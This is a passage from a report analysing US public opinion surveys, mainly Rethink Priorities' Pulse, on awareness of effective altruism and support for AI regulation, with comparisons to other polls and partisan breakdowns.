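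The sample of people who had not heard of EA was much larger. At the end of the survey, they read a short description of a community that uses reasoning and evidence to do good and mostly favours charities tackling global poverty, factory farming or long-term dangers such as AI. Moss thought it notable that they were more positive than people who had already encountered EA. But the two groups contain different kinds of people, and those new to EA were reacting to a single, rather favourable description.

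Positive opinion fell from 64% to 57% between the waves, a statistically detectable drop that Elsey and Moss consider small. Most of it came from people becoming neutral, since the neutral share rose from about 27% to 36% while the negative share fell slightly. Positive opinion fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. The description mentions global poverty, so the argument over foreign aid may have made some Republicans less positive, but the drop appeared in almost every group.

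### Organisations and people

OpenAI is by far the best known of the organisations that Pulse classes as related to EA. In Wave 2, 62% of adults said they had heard of it, seven points more than in Wave 1 and about as many as had heard of Doctors Without Borders (63%). Pulse includes OpenAI because of EA's links with AI safety and reports that some current or former OpenAI board members were motivated by EA principles, but this doesn't imply that the company belongs to the movement. Recognition of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rose by two points to 18%. Elsey and Moss attribute both increases to the growing popularity of ChatGPT.

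Recognition of FTX fell by three points to 16%, and recognition of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, fell by two points to 20%. Both are still far better known than EA. At most about 2% of adults show any knowledge of EA, so at least nine in ten of those who recognise Bankman-Fried's name apparently know nothing about the movement he promoted.

Few US adults know the organisations more closely tied to EA. About 6% claimed to know GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and 4% Open Philanthropy. Around 1% claimed to know 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom are both prominent within EA, but about as many people claimed to know them as claimed to know "Jim Spacer", a person the researchers made up.

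Most of these figures are based on unchecked claims, and some probably reflect mistaken identity. The Humane League, an animal charity, did surprisingly well in Wave 1. Readers suggested that people were confusing it with the Humane Society or the pop group The Human League, and Moss agreed that the Humane Society was a likely explanation.

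## What do the results say about AI regulation, and who has used them?

Pulse offers only indirect evidence on AI regulation, because none of its published results come from a question about a particular law or rule. Rethink Priorities asked about policy in its 2023 polls, and other organisations have asked since. Most Americans favour regulation in these surveys, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the answer choices. Pulse appears to have influenced a few charities but hardly any policy.

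### What Pulse asks about policy

The danger stance is the closest thing to a policy question, but respondents give it a single rating even though it includes several remedies, from more research to a pause. The average rating in Wave 2 was positive, but it could have been positive even if no respondent wanted a pause. Low ratings are also ambiguous, because a respondent might doubt the danger, or accept it but dislike regulation.

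After Wave 1, Rethink Priorities concluded that the public seemed receptive to AI regulation. That is plausible, but respondents would have to rate the danger and each remedy separately to show which kinds of regulation they would accept.

Rethink Priorities may also have unpublished answers. Funders and charities have requested particular questions in each wave of Pulse, and the June 2023 poll included three more AI questions that Rethink Priorities kept for private analysis.

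### What the 2023 polls found

The April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults followed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. The question mentioned that some technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the view of others who disagreed. An estimated 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

YouGov had recently found higher support, between 58% and 61%, with three versions of a similar question. Elsey and Moss thought their own more neutral wording might explain the difference. It can't explain all of it, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing argument and still got 60% support.

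The same poll asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. An estimated 70% said yes and 21% said no. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Sampling error alone can't explain the 15-point gap in support. News about AI may have changed some minds in the three months between the polls, and the polls also recruited respondents differently, so the 70% is not a precise measure of support.

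Fear of extinction can't account for most of the support for FDA-style regulation. Only 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years, so at least 48% favoured such regulation without thinking extinction that likely. People who worried more about AI were more likely to support a pause, but Rethink Priorities found no robust link between worry and support for regulation. Pulse doesn't measure demand for regulation, and a rise in the worry it does measure is therefore weak evidence that demand has risen.

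In June 2023, 59% of adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. Half put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 15% or less. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% said there was no chance. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies based on it.

Disagreement with the CAIS statement on AI is no better a guide to views on regulation. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed a new sample of 1,101 people and analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed with the statement. The sample was not weighted to match the population, and one explanation could contain several reasons.

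| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| AI will remain under human control | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0 |

Many of the people with other priorities objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and climate change came up often. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% versus 28%). One person who thought the threat was still distant pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Not everyone who disagreed with the statement opposed regulation, since several people who dismissed extinction still wanted someone to monitor AI or control its use.

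### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In a newer poll, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

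Slowing AI development is more popular than stopping it. Also in September 2026, Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Of those asked, 47% chose slowing development, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

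A pause gets much more support when people can also support other measures. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. The institute has an interest in the result, having published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its question differed from Quinnipiac's. Still, the gap between two-thirds and 30% suggests that many people who would accept a pause would prefer something milder.

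Specific safety rules get the most support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey that asked 1,690 adults about three such rules. The table compares the results with answers to other questions, including a Rutgers question that made people choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation.

| Proposal | Survey | In favour (%) |
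|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results | Verasight | 89 |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight | 89 |
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University | 86 |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight | 80 |
| Strict rather than minimal regulation | Rutgers | 59 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | Quinnipiac University | 30 |

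The questions and samples differ, so small gaps mean little. But support is clearly lower where people had to weigh a proposal against an attractive alternative. Quinnipiac's 86% is impressive because the question mentioned a drawback, slower development, and only 9% were opposed, though many respondents may have seen slower development as a benefit. None of these questions mentioned higher prices or losing ground to China, which opponents of an actual bill would be sure to bring up.

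The polls also show a general demand for the government to do more. In a Fox News poll, nearly 8 in 10 registered voters thought it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who hold that view may have no particular rule in mind, or may want incompatible laws.

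### Could safety proposals win support from both parties?

Rethink Priorities suggested after Wave 1 that Republicans and Democrats could agree on AI regulation, on the evidence that they rated AI risk about equally as a cause. But a cause rating measures how much a problem matters to people, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the government should step in.

In Wave 2, Rethink Priorities found that Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans and agreed more strongly with the danger stance. That stance mentions regulation, so some Republicans may have agreed with it less because they dislike regulation, rather than because they doubt the danger. That can't be the full explanation, however, because Democrats were also more worried, and the worry question mentions no remedy.

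The April 2023 poll is consistent with the idea that Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the role of government than about the risk from AI. Democrats favoured FDA-style regulation more than Republicans did, but support for a pause did not differ by party. Elsey and Moss suggested that some respondents might have pictured companies pausing voluntarily. A slightly higher share of Republicans than Democrats named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction (6% against 3%).

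More recent polls give figures by party for several different questions. Two are from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, and the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports on the other poll.

| Question | Source | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
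|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88 | 83 |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | 76 | 64 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76 | 54 |

Most people in both parties gave the cautious answer to each question, which supports Rethink Priorities' suggestion. The five-point gap between the parties on the off switch could easily be chance, since the survey's margin of error is 4.2 points. But an off switch is hard to object to, and the gap is wider for a formal government review and wider still for the pace of development.

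When AP-NORC asked about priorities, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it highly important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm. A law that slowed AI development to keep it under control might therefore be hard to pass, because many Republicans would have to choose between human control of AI and their economic and competitive goals. Fortune reports that President Trump has cited competition with China in opposing a slowdown.

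Support for AI regulation among voters doesn't guarantee support among politicians. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither.

### Why agreement may not lead to action

Surveys like Pulse are much better at measuring which policies people would accept than which they would act to support, because agreeing with a survey question takes almost no effort. Signing a petition, calling a representative or switching one's vote takes more, and voting based on AI means giving less weight to other issues, such as inflation.

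*From Catastrophic to Concrete* aims to mobilise the public in favour of regulation. In October 2025 it tested which messages would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition. It used 18 messages written for the study, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

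With this method, called maximum difference scaling, people can't agree with everything, as they can when they rate Pulse's stances. Jobs ranked first on average and existential risk last, but the detailed results are less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, and the researchers recorded which messages people found compelling, not whether they later signed or called. The results therefore can't show that the winning messages would get anyone to act or that the losing ones would fail. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero, the point at which people pick messages as best and worst equally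 often. Different messages about extinction might have done better.

Their focus groups give another reason for doubt. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that is typical, even the strongest theme in the test may make people very anxious without leading them to put much pressure on Congress.

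Internet searches record what people do rather than what they tell a survey. The paper reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news coverage of suicides linked to AI chatbots led to a rise. As in the message test, a concrete harm got more of a response than a warning about humanity, though searching takes much less commitment than campaigning.

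According to the paper, officials and organised interests have more control over policy when few voters rank an issue among their top priorities. Few respondents to The Argument's poll ranked AI that highly, but that could be changing. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in several major election races, though a voter who opposes a local data centre may have no opinion on safety testing.

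### Who has used the results?

Rethink Priorities has promoted its findings on regulation to the press, but these came from its 2023 polls. Its press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (September 2023) came out ten months before Pulse and summarised the April and June polls and the follow-up on disagreement. The full headline says that most Americans support regulation, "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority". This implies that the belief explains the support, but the polls couldn't establish a connection because the regulation figure came from April and the global priority figure from June.

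The release also wrongly gives 7.9% as the share of people who disagreed because AI was not yet a threat. The correct figure is 21.6%. The 7.9% is the share who gave that reason and also said that other priorities mattered more.

There is no sign that lawmakers, campaigners or policy writers have made much use of Pulse. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Elsey replied that its findings had appeared in wider discussions, perhaps especially on AI, but didn't name a policy or decision it had changed. One likely reason is that Pulse has little to offer someone drafting a bill. A legislator who wants evidence of support for independent safety reviews can instead cite a poll that included a question about them.

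Pulse has been more useful to charities and the people who fund them. Elsey said that in each wave a handful of them had requested questions and later given positive feedback on the answers, although the team had mostly used its own judgement about what to ask. The Wave 1 report mentions one such request, from an unnamed source, for a question about whether it is both possible and morally good for most Americans to give 10% of their income to charities that help people in low-income countries. More adults disagreed than agreed, and more than three times as many disagreed strongly as agreed strongly.

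Elsey also thought that the figures on awareness of effective altruism had changed how far some organisations, including Rethink Priorities, believed the movement had reached. The reader found this helpful but still wanted to know which decisions had depended on Pulse. The clearest example came from an EA organiser in the Netherlands, whose group had commissioned research on whether awareness was similarly low among the Dutch because of the low US figures. Without waiting for the results, the group had moved some resources into reaching new audiences, to test whether that would achieve more than further work with people who already knew about EA.
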